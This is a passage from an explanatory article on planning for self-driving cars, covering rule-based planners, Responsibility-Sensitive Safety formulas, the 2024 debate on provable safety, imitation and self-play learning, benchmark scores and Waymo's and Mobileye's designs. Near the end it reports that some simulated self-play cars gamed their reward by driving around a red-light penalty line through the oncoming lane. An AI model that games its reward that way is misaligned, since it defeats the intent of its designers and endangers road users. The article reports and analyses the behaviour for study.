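Written rules let engineers look for failures in advance, and they also make the planner repeatable. The same description of a scene produces the same decision every time, so an engineer can replay a failure, change a rule and confirm that the change worked. This applies only to the planner, so the car may still behave differently on the same street if the recognition software describes it differently on a cloudy day. Because the rules are already close to mathematics, people can also prove things about them.

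The drawback, according to *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (2017), is that state machines rely heavily on the designer working out in advance how to handle different situations. The survey *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) names uncertainty and complex city traffic as the main difficulty for state machines. Stanford's car Junior did use one successfully in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a US military contest for driverless cars.

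Programmers may provide a default for situations that no rule covers. A test car described in *Towards Full Automated Drive in Urban Environments* (2017) had an ERROR state for problems that its state machine did not handle, and entering it switched off the automated driving. That works if a person is sitting behind the wheel. It is worse when a strange scene matches the description of a familiar one, because the car applies the familiar rule without entering an error state, and nobody is warned that the rule is wrong.

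When rules miss a situation, developers usually add more cases. Baidu's *开发者说丨Planning 模块源代码分析*, an article for developers about the company's Apollo driving software, describes a planner that sorts driving into scenarios. The article lists being easy to extend as an advantage of this design, and acknowledges that the planner may miss special scenarios, which developers can then add.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

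A different approach is to write a few rules general enough that nobody has to list the scenarios. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* because they thought road testing could never provide enough evidence of safety. They wanted a death rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers. Showing this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the testing would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

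They did not try to guarantee that the car would never be in a crash. A car boxed in on a highway can do nothing to stop its neighbors from driving into it, and the only sure way to avoid such positions is to stay in the parking lot. Their aim was that the car should never be part of the cause of a crash. They borrowed the idea from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and turned one reading of it into formulas. The formulas express five rules:

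1. Don't hit the car in front from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

Under the third rule, a car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction. The fifth covers mistakes by others. In Mobileye's example, an object suddenly appears in the car's path, and the car must swerve into the next lane if that won't cause a different collision, even if swerving breaks a rule about lane markings.

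For each pair of vehicles, RSS defines a safe distance along the road and another sideways. A situation is dangerous when the vehicles are closer than both safe distances at once. The car must then make the "proper response", usually braking or ceasing to move sideways. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the test for danger uses only present quantities, such as speeds and positions, so the car can check it at any moment, and the proof covers what happens afterward. The article adds that any such proof requires assumptions about what other vehicles will do.

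### The safe following distance

The formula for the first rule imagines the worst case that the follower has to allow for. The leader brakes as hard as it can. The follower speeds up for the whole of its response time, then brakes only as hard as it has promised to. The shortest safe gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

or zero if this comes out negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
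|---|---|---|
| *d* | Gap from the follower's front to the leader's rear | to be found |
| *v* | Follower's speed | 20 m/s |
| *u* | Leader's speed | 20 m/s |
| *ρ* | Response time before the follower brakes | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Follower's greatest acceleration during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| *b* | Weakest braking the follower will apply after that | 4 m/s² |
| *B* | Hardest braking expected of the leader | 8 m/s² |

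At 20 m/s (45 mph), the follower covers 10.4 meters during its response time and reaches 21.5 m/s. It needs another 57.8 meters to stop. The leader stops in 25 meters, and the follower can use that stretch of road too. The safe gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 meters. The two-second rule that many people learn in driving lessons gives 40 meters.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front. Before any collision, the gap must shrink to the minimum safe distance, which is just long enough for the follower to stop in the worst case. If the follower then makes the proper response, it either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the leader, and it may not set off again until the gap is safe. The same reasoning applies each time the gap shrinks to this minimum during the drive. They extend the argument to lane changes, junctions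 and pedestrians, and conclude that if every road user followed RSS, there would be no collisions.

The proof holds only if the numbers in the table are right. If worn brakes or a wet road mean that the follower can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs a gap of about 101 meters. If its software still sets *b* to 4 m/s², it keeps a gap of only 43 meters and, in the worst case, hits the stationary leader at about 15 m/s (34 mph) despite following the rule as programmed. The leader can also stop faster than the rule assumes. If it hits a fallen boulder and stops instantly, the follower needs 68 meters because the leader covers no distance while stopping.

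Cautious values make the assumptions more likely to hold, but they lengthen every gap the car must keep. If *B* were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to choose reasonable values. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing self-driving cars, builds on RSS but shortens the RSS distances because they are deliberately conservative.

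### Ice, worn brakes and slime eels

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examine how much braking and the safe gap between cars can vary in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study paid for by Intel, then Mobileye's owner. Braking depends on the road surface, the slope, the tires and the temperature of the brakes, and a car in a tight bend has less grip left for stopping. With both cars at 25 m/s, the safe gap in their examples ranges from 1.4 meters, for a follower with excellent brakes behind a leader with poor ones, to 727 meters, for a follower on ice behind a leader on a good surface. A car that always kept a 727-meter gap would be useless on a dry road.

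They also found a gap in the original formula. It compares only where the two cars come to rest, which is enough when the follower has the weaker brakes. If the braking figures in the example are swapped, so that the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the follower is still speeding up when the leader starts to brake, and would hit it before the follower's stronger brakes took effect. The corrected formula requires 2.4 meters. The error is small and easy to fix, and engineers could find it because the rule was written down. But it shows that a proof can be valid while the formula is wrong for cases outside the proof's assumptions.

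They list events that break the assumptions, including a lead car sliding backward down an icy hill, sudden brake failure, and a road made slippery by a spilled cargo of slime eels. No values of *b* and *B* could cover all of these and still let the car drive normally.

Instead, Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating domain into many small ones, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving a safe distance for each. The car must then judge which one it is in, and that judgment is probabilistic, so the uncertainty is now in choosing the formula rather than in the formula itself. This is still useful because engineers can test the car's judgment of road conditions separately, but the guarantee for the whole car is no more reliable than that judgment.

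The proof also assumes that the car correctly detects what is around it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if the perception software misses a vehicle ahead, no one can guarantee that the car will obey even the first rule.

### The 2024 debate about provably safe cars

In 2024, people on LessWrong argued about these limits. Some AI safety researchers hope to prove mathematically that AI systems are safe, but skeptics reply that nobody can do this for systems that act in the physical world. David Manheim, who studies AI risk, offered self-driving cars as a counterexample in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* and proposed three layers of guarantee.

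The lowest layer is the basic software that runs everything else. Programmers can already prove that a small operating-system core will never deadlock and will always finish its work within a set time. The next layer is the sensors, where engineers would use measured failure rates and backup equipment to show that the car seldom misses another vehicle or a person, which gives a probability rather than a proof. The top layer is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which defines driving that doesn't cause crashes. Since neural networks are too poorly understood to verify directly, simpler proven code could limit what a learned driver is allowed to do.

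Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called Manheim's post a misrepresentation. Manheim had originally written that if other cars followed the rules, RSS cars would only "have" accidents when their sensors were wrong. Habryka answered that RSS didn't even mention pedestrians, and that a car with perfect sensors could crash in other ways. The road might be more slippery than the car estimates, the software might misread the road's layout from accurate sensor data, or an obstruction might force the car to leave the marked road for a few meters.

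RSS does cover pedestrians, contrary to Habryka's claim. The 2017 paper has a section on them, and Mobileye's public summary of the fourth rule discusses children at a school drop-off. After looking at the paper, Habryka called its treatment cursory and objected that it assumes pedestrians also follow RSS. The theorem that nobody ever collides does make that assumption, but the rules for a single car are more demanding. On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, the car must always be able to stay at least half a meter from someone standing in the road. But where a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, a car with a green light may pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

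The objections about slippery and misread roads are correct, as the 43-meter example shows. Manheim replied that they belong to ordinary engineering analysis, which already deals with failure rates. Engineers would handle them that way, but the result is then an estimate of risk that relies partly on a proof. He also conceded the point about wording and changed "have" to "cause".

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, wrote that Manheim was following the standard methods of safety engineering, which work well for known hazards. But a car also has to detect when its software is uncertain, so that it can slow down. Dietterich considered this solved for random variation within familiar data, but not for things unlike anything in the data. Software can flag an object as new only if its internal representation separates new things from familiar ones, and he believed that nobody could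 guarantee this. Prediction has the same weakness, since the car will meet toddlers, kangaroos and people on vehicles that no one has invented yet. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved".

Manheim agreed with that in general but said it didn't affect the narrower task of designing cars that do not cause accidents. This reply is only partly successful. It answers the demand that a car prevent every possible harm, which no human driver could meet either. But a car that fails to recognize a new kind of scooter and hits it has caused a crash by any definition, including that of RSS. A guarantee of never being at fault therefore depends on perception just as much as a guarantee of never crashing, and the failure rates in Manheim's second layer come from conditions that somebody thought to measure. The 2018 Uber crash was a failure at this level.

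A car may crash very rarely even if nobody can prove that it is safe, and Dietterich's argument includes no estimate of how often unfamiliar objects lead to harm. Dietterich suggested speaking of "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim liked the phrase and added it to the post's title.

### Never at fault and rarely in a crash

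Much of the disagreement between Manheim and Habryka came from the difference between causing a crash and being in one. RSS defines a road user as responsible for a crash if it did not make the proper response. Suppose a car is following another at a safe distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle. If the follower can't stop in time and has no room to swerve, it hits the stationary vehicle from behind. Although the follower's passengers are hurt, RSS does not hold it responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the leader was also keeping a safe distance.

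Deciding who caused a crash is also harder than the formulas suggest. One commenter on Manheim's post asked who would be to blame if a car slid on oil from an overturned truck, or on ice that the city should have cleared, and noted that a company has an interest in rules that put the fault on someone else. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) describes how RSS can assign responsibility in a way that makes little sense when a vehicle helps other road users by departing from the proper response.

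The argument from average risk counts every crash, whoever caused it. For example, over the same distance, human drivers might have 400 crashes, one self-driving car 300 with none its fault, and another 80 with 20 its fault. Only the first car fully meets the aim of RSS, but the second is much safer to share a road with. The fifth rule prevents some of the crashes that other people's mistakes would cause, because it requires a car to avoid them when it can, but it can't prevent them all. In the IIHS study, the Waymo car was not the main contributor to most of its police-reportable crashes, so a car that merely never caused a crash could still have been in all of those.

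Mobileye has since added a second standard to its method. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) write that how safe is safe enough remains unsettled, and they discuss the average time between failures as one measure of safety. According to aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, Mobileye now requires that this time be at least as long as for human drivers and that the system take no unreasonable risks. The system's supplier decides which risks are unreasonable and must disclose that decision.

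## Learned control and combined systems

A learned controller doesn't need most of the written descriptions that a rule-based planner relies on, but it depends on what its training contained. Developers train driving models mainly by having them imitate recorded human driving or practice in simulation, and the two methods leave different gaps in the training.

### Learning from recorded driving

In imitation learning, developers record what human drivers do and adjust a model until its output matches the recording. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced a very small model of this kind, PDM-Open. It takes the center line of the route for the next 120 meters and the car's motion over the last two seconds, and predicts the car's position at every half second for the next eight seconds. Training on about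 177,000 recorded moments minimized the distance between those positions and the ones the human drivers reached. The model receives no information about other vehicles, yet it forecast human driving better than any other planner in the comparison.

It was much worse at driving. When it controlled a simulated car, small errors in its predictions moved the car off the path a human would have taken. The next prediction started from a position that the recordings rarely contain, so it was less accurate. In one scene the car eventually left the road.

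Engineers call this compounding error. Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong in familiar situations. If it always recovers at once, a 15-second drive contains 0.15 bad decisions on average. If the first mistake takes the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later decision is also bad, the average is about 11. For a 30-second drive it is about 41, so the number of bad decisions grows almost with the square of the driving time. Real models fall between these extremes, depending on how well they recover.

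Recordings of human driving contain few recoveries to learn from, because people seldom get into trouble. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, at American crash rates, a fleet would record a collision about once in 16,000 hours of driving, and that capturing a single rare event costs more than $1 million.

Imitation also encourages shortcuts. A car that is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later, so a model can forecast well by copying the last action. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of learned planners. This shortcut may explain why, when Dauner and colleagues added the car's recent motion to a version of PDM-Open that had no center line, its forecasting score rose from 69 to 72 out of 100 but its driving score fell from 51 to 38.

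One remedy is to let the model drive, collect the situations it encounters, and have an expert supply the right action for each before training continues. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies one such method, DAgger, to a model that drives from simulated camera views.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the model drives in a simulator and receives a numerical reward based on the results. Training makes the model more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. Because the simulation continues after the model makes a mistake, the training data includes near misses and recoveries that no fleet of real cars would record.

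The best-known driving example is Gigaflow, a simulator from Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to train a driving model without any human data. In self-play, copies of the same model control all the moving road users, so the traffic gets more competent as the model does. The reward is a weighted sum that includes points for reaching a destination and staying in the lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. Each simulated driver gets its own random reward weights, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights and a few go against the flow of traffic. The model receives its own weights as an input but not those of its neighbors, so it has to learn to cope with drivers whose intentions are hidden from it.

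Most driving is uneventful, even in a simulator, so the training program discarded up to 80% of the experience and kept the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. A full run covered 1.6 billion kilometers in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

### Scenes that nobody described

A learned planner can respond sensibly to a new scene because it computes its action from quantities such as distance, size and speed, and similar inputs tend to produce similar actions. Gigaflow represents every static obstacle as a vehicle that doesn't move. A model that has learned to drive around these obstacles in many sizes and places could probably drive around a fallen sofa, as long as the perception software detects a solid object there.

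Without scripted scenarios, Gigaflow's driver learned to merge from several lanes into one beside an accident and to make multi-point turns when something blocked the road. In one test, it briefly entered the oncoming lane to get away from a car accelerating toward it from behind.

Varied training can greatly reduce collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), drivers trained by self-play on 10 maps had an at-fault collision rate of 42.8% in testing. The rate fell to 3.2% with 10,000 maps and did not clearly improve further with 50,000, when it was 3.8%.

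Training that is varied in one respect may not be varied in another. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested a driver trained by self-play in 1,000 difficult scenes with different kinds of traffic. It scored 60 out of 100 among drivers trained as it had been, but 39 among replayed human drivers. They conclude that such models overfit to the traffic they trained with. But the score of a rule-based planner, which had no training traffic to overfit to, also fell, from 29 to 21. Replayed drivers follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, so some of the drop probably came from harder traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the related concern that drivers trained only to maximize reward may behave in ways that people on the road can't predict.

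### Planner tests in 2023 and 2024

Dauner and colleagues found that rules generalized better than learning, contrary to what many researchers expected. They tested planners on 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Planners were scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores for progress, comfort and keeping clear of other vehicles, and usually zero for causing a collision. The Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula from 2000, scored 77, and the best learned planner scored 72.

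The paper's own rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, scored 92. It runs the formula with five target speeds and three positions in the lane, which gives 15 candidate paths. It simulates each path for four seconds, scores it for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even the best path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

A driving system with a learned part won the 2023 nuPlan competition. The learned part adjusted only the planned positions more than two seconds ahead, and the simulated car's controller used only the first two seconds of the plan. The learned part therefore didn't change the driving, but it improved the forecasting score, which counted toward the prize.

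This result was fair evidence against the claim that rules can't generalize, but the conditions suited PDM-Closed. It had perfect information about the road and other vehicles, and its formula for choosing paths closely resembled the benchmark's scoring. It couldn't change lanes, but ordinary nuPlan scenes rarely require that.

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, therefore built interPlan, a set of 80 altered nuPlan scenes. They include roadworks, crashed cars, people stepping out near a bus stop, and lane changes in dense traffic. The planners were not trained on these scenes. PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42, and the best learned planners scored 25.

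These low scores combine very different failures. In the 30 lane-change scenes, PDM-Closed never collided but also never reached the lane it needed. Urban Driver, which imitates human driving, avoided collisions in only 47% of those scenes. At accident sites, PDM-Closed stopped behind the wreck and stayed there, which also scores zero. For the argument from average risk, a car that stands still should be scored differently from one that hits someone.

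Hallgarten and colleagues then let a language model choose a maneuver, such as overtaking or waiting, and left the exact path to PDM-Closed. The best version scored 53. It reached the right lane in 43% of the lane-change scenes but collided in 13%. It also tended to switch between overtaking and waiting until it got stuck, and its choice often contradicted its written analysis of the scene. The title of *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) suggests that this last problem at least partly remains in later models.

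### The results since 2025

Gigaflow's driver, trained by self-play, scored 93.8 on the nuPlan scenes where PDM-Closed had scored 92.1, reversing the 2023 ranking on ordinary scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each of its 15 collisions there and attributed them all to the simulation or to other road users, such as pedestrians who walked into a stopped car. On a larger benchmark, the driver had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they judged five of those collisions to be avoidable and the driver's fault.

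*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports the best score so far on interPlan's 80 unusual scenes. Its model, from the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition, also learned by self-play. The table combines the paper's figures with those of Hallgarten and colleagues.

| Planner | How it decides | Ordinary nuPlan scenes | interPlan's 80 unusual scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 50 | 4 |
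| DTPP | Learned scoring of candidate paths | 73 | 25 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules, 15 candidate paths | 92 | 42 |
| SPDM | Rules, 60 candidate paths | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| TerraZero | Self-play | 94.2 | 70.9 |

TerraZero's result does not show that the model can handle unforeseen conditions, because its simulator generates roadworks, clusters of crashed vehicles and pedestrians crossing illegally. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that interPlan's scenes resemble those in the model's training. Hallgarten and colleagues had meant interPlan to test planners on situations outside their training, but by 2026 these situations were rare yet expected, and the model had learned to handle them. Developers can turn many unforeseen conditions into expected ones this way, which is real progress, but a test of the unforeseen needs new scenes each time.

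SPDM, a variant of PDM-Closed, scored 42 on interPlan with 15 candidate paths and 63.7 with 60. Wu and colleagues present this as a trade-off because its score on ordinary scenes fell, but the drop was less than one point. Much of PDM-Closed's weakness apparently came from considering too few paths. Comparisons between papers are rough, however. Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, has a score of 25.8 on interPlan in Wu and colleagues' table and 52.9 in *GRID-Planner* (2026).

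Distelzweig and colleagues got their best results by combining rules with a learned model. Their planner uses the rule-based PDM-Closed as long as at least one of its candidate paths is acceptable, and otherwise switches to a model trained by self-play. In 1,000 random scenes with ordinary simulated traffic, the rules alone scored 64, the learned model alone 59 and the combination 66. In 1,000 difficult scenes, the scores were 24, 47 and 48 respectively. Across both sets of scenes and eight kinds of traffic, the combination came first in 15 of 16 comparisons. On the interPlan benchmark, however, it scored 43, barely more than either part alone.

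### Driving from camera images

All these planners received a ready-made description of the scene. Look's experiment is closer to real driving because its planners received the imperfect output of learned perception software. Look kept the perception of UniAD, an end-to-end system, unchanged and replaced its learned planner with 16 combinations of textbook methods. The test ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images from recordings of real streets and inserts cars that stand still, cross the tested car's path or steer at it.

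Nine of the 16 textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. It searches for a path the car can physically drive around stationary obstacles, then computes speeds and steering that keep the car clear of where moving vehicles will be. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenes, while the best textbook planner hit one in 13. The textbook planner had no advantage against cars that steered at the tested car.

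Hand-written planners are therefore not obsolete, but some learned drivers are stronger than UniAD. A newer one scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenes. Xiong and colleagues, also at Applied Intuition, report 54.8 for TerraTransfer++ on another version of the test. They first train one model by self-play on simple geometric scenes. A second model then learns to choose the same actions from camera images, without copying a human driver. Part of TerraTransfer++'s lead may come from extra training on 300,000 HUGSIM images. In the hardest group of scenes, where most of the inserted cars steer at the tested car, no system in Look's comparison scored above 29 out of 100.

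### What simulation scores leave out

The simulator caused some of the failures in these tests. Hallgarten and colleagues looked at 51 ordinary nuPlan scenes in which PDM-Closed had scored below 60. In 20 of them, the simulation had gone wrong, for example by starting the car off the road or making an object appear just in front of it. In another eight, the simulated traffic did something unrealistically dangerous.

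A good score may also depend on the simulator's physics. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving models on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them in a real car. Their early models took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, because the simulator had no limit on tire grip. The models also made no useful progress in a second simulator, CARLA, until the researchers randomly varied how strongly the cars responded to steering and acceleration during training. Moving from simulation to a real road could cause similar failures.

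Simulated crash rates can't substitute for real ones either. Gigaflow's driver averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note for reference that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash. But for that run they set every simulated driver to prioritize safety and reduced the random disturbances. They acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception.

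The main thing the benchmark omits that the break-even formula needs is how often unusual situations occur. Its designers choose how much of the test involves roadworks and jaywalkers, and that share need not match real streets. A score of 71 on unusual scenes doesn't give *f*, the share of human crashes that happen in unforeseen conditions, or *k*, how much more often than people the car crashes in those conditions.

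### Waymo's design in 2026

Waymo, the company with the most driverless miles, uses a combined system. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes replacing many specialized programs, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for reading traffic lights, with a few large models. These take in data from cameras, lidar and radar, along with a detailed map that the system treats as one more source of information. Waymo says it made the change because a large model can work out from data what matters in a scene, whereas engineers' assumptions had been brittle.

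Waymo rejects a pure end-to-end system for driverless service because it would be hard to find out why such a system made a decision. A separate layer in the car therefore checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning, so part of the check is itself learned, unlike the short list of rules in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

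Waymo uses another model, the Critic, to find bad driving in the millions of road miles its fleet covers each week and in a far larger amount of simulation. The Critic works on records of past driving, so it can help fix the next version of the driving software but can't stop a car from making a mistake now. For scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, Waymo uses models that combine images and language.

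### Tesla's approach and Mobileye's objection

Tesla has promoted its camera-based Full Self-Driving software as an end-to-end system, with no hand-written code connecting separate parts. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024), by the heads of Tesla's competitor Mobileye, argues for a "compound system", in which engineers divide the task among several parts and choose how each one works.

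The argument starts from two sources of error in any learned system. Bias is error from a design too simple to represent the world. Variance is error from fitting the training data too closely, which makes the system do badly on new cases. A compound system first turns sensor data into a description of the scene, with objects, lanes and measurements, and then plans from it. This adds bias because the description may leave out something important, but it reduces variance because each part has a smaller task and needs far less data. An end-to-end system avoids the bias of a fixed description but needs enormous amounts of data to reduce variance.

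Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz illustrate the difficulty with a calculation. Suppose a system fails once in a million hours, and the failures come from 1,000 rare situations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any hour. A million cars each driving an hour a day will together meet about one of these situations per day. To fail only once in 10 million hours, which is Mobileye's target, the developers must find and fix 900 of the 1,000. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that this would take about three years, even if every fix worked and caused no new problem.

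That estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that the fleet keeps finding a new situation every day. When half of the situations are left, the fleet finds one every two days, and when 100 are left, one every ten days. On Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's assumptions, the whole job takes a little over six years, but the time depends heavily on how the risk is spread. If the same failure rate came from only ten situations, each 100 times as likely, the fleet would find nine of them in under three weeks. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that nobody knows the real distribution.

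The calculation also assumes that each fix covers only one situation. A learned model may improve on several related situations at once, though retraining can also make it worse at something else. Engineers who write rules also have to discover the same rare situations. Mobileye's comparison with Tesla is also dated. It relied on public data from 2024 showing about 300 miles between critical interventions by the human supervisor, which are not the same as crashes.

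The two designs are more alike than their slogans make them sound. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz note that Tesla's cars display the objects around them, and infer that its network learns to describe the scene as well as to drive. They think this is a good idea and give an example of how it could help with rare objects. A camera will record an unusual farm vehicle at the side of the road far more often than directly ahead. A network that has to label everything in view learns from all those sightings, while one trained only on steering learns mostly from the few in which the vehicle was in the way.

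Tesla's system also contains human rules, though less visibly, in the selection of its training data. People often roll through stop signs, and a network that imitates them will too, so Tesla had to remove those examples. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that selecting data this way takes the place of hand-written code, and that mistakes may be harder to find there.

In 2024, they cited Waymo as evidence that an engineered system could drive safely. Waymo has since moved toward fewer and larger models, as end-to-end developers recommend, but it has kept the separate check that Mobileye would want.

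### What a safety layer can catch

A safety layer helps in an unforeseen condition if the driving model chooses a bad path but the layer still receives correct information about obstacles. Like the car-following formula, it needs an object's position but does not need to identify the object.

In Look's results, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these (17%), the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so perception was good enough to avoid the crash. Perception did not necessarily cause the other 151 crashes, because some of the inserted cars aim at the tested car and may be impossible to avoid. A safety layer also has an easier task than these planners, since it only has to reject a path, not finish the route.

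If the driver and the layer use the same perception software, neither detects an object that the software misses. Suppose a learned driver proposes 1,000 dangerous paths and the layer fails to stop 1% of them at random, so 10 get through. If 100 of the 1,000 instead involve an object that the shared software didn't detect, the layer passes all of those and about nine of the others, for a total of 109. The layer still stops most of the dangerous paths, but anyone who assumed independent errors would have underestimated the number that get through by a factor of about 11. Shared misses seem most likely with unfamiliar objects.

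Separate sensors reduce this problem, because lidar can measure the shape of something that a camera-based model fails to recognize. Separate software and training data would reduce it further. Waymo calls its layer independent, but does not explain in its description whether the layer has its own perception or whether it learned from the same driving data as the main models.

The layer can also block the right action. To get past a wreck, a car may have to cross into the oncoming lane. Hallgarten and colleagues had to switch off nuPlan's penalty for doing so at their accident sites, because any planner that passed a wreck would otherwise have lost points. A layer that never allowed this crossing would leave the car stuck behind the wreck. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tries to deal with this problem by adding recovery maneuvers to a learned driver, with a rule-based check on which ones the car may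 carry out, but someone still has to decide what the check allows.

### Rules or learning

Few developers now have to choose between rules and learning. Even the self-play drivers, which learn without imitating anyone, depend on rules that people wrote into the reward. Putting a rule in the reward doesn't make it easier to write. Sisask and colleagues penalized their simulated cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined. They had to watch recordings to find the mistake, whereas a programmer could find the same mistake in a rule-based planner by reading the code.

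Developers must still choose whether the rules or the learned model makes the final decision when the two conflict. In Distelzweig and colleagues' planner, the rules control the car until they find no acceptable path, and then the learned model takes over. In Waymo's design, the large models control the car and the checking layer can override them. The first arrangement helps the car keep moving but relies on the learned model in unfamiliar conditions where the rules have failed. The second is more likely to leave the car stationary, and whether that is safer depends on where it stops.

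## How often the unforeseen happens, and what the car does then

The argument from average risk still lacks a value for *fk*, the ratio of the car's crashes in unforeseen conditions to all crashes by human drivers over the same distance. *fk* equals the rate at which the car meets unforeseen conditions, times the chance that it then crashes, divided by the human crash rate.

### Why rare events are hard to learn

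Liu and Feng (2024) call the shortage of dangerous situations in driving data the "curse of rarity" (*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*). They write that in perception, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, but the usual methods for correcting unbalanced data can handle ratios of only about a thousand to one.

They also prove that training has more random error when safety-critical examples are rare. A model learns through many small adjustments, each based on an average over a batch of examples. Suppose one example in a million is safety-critical and the rest contribute nothing on average. The variance of that average, a measure of its random error, is then at least a million times what it would be if the calculation left out the ordinary examples. The problem gets worse as a car improves, because a safer car has fewer dangerous moments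 to learn from.

Liu and Feng suggest training mainly on rare events, building models that reason better about new situations, and making dangerous situations less frequent, for instance through defensive driving. They note that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours, so it must be possible to learn without millions of examples.

The curse of rarity is that rare events are hard to learn from, which doesn't mean that they do much harm. If an event becomes ten times rarer, a model has fewer chances to learn from it, but the event also causes a tenth of the damage per mile. The skeptic of 2020 must also assume that there are enough different rare events for their combined harm to be large.

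### Many small risks

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, has argued for that premise since at least 2018. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix everything they see.

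| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during testing | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Rate of surprises after the fixes | Close to zero, with luck | Once in 1.01 million miles |

In the second world, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful fixes make almost no difference. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very rare events together make up a large share of the total. The suggestion that real roads are like this has a question mark after it in the slides.

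Koopman sounds more certain in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, which describes the number of edge cases as infinite for practical purposes. One reason is that ordinary things combine in new ways. For example, a car at a stop sign should wait for a pedestrian who is resting a hand on the pole, and then go. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around.

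However, Koopman counts anything that is scarce in the training data as an edge case, even if it is common on the road. By this definition, every mistake by a car without an equipment fault involves an edge case. The definition may be useful to engineers deciding what data to collect, but it can't help measure *fk*, because it also covers mistakes in conditions that the developers expected.

### Whether an endless list means a high rate

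In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) argued that edge cases never end and that nobody knew how to build a car that could deal with this. California had just allowed Cruise and Waymo to run their taxis around the clock throughout San Francisco. Within about a week, one car had got stuck in concrete and ten others had stalled in a busy street after losing their remote connection. Marcus called it "insane" to expand the service without a solution to edge cases.

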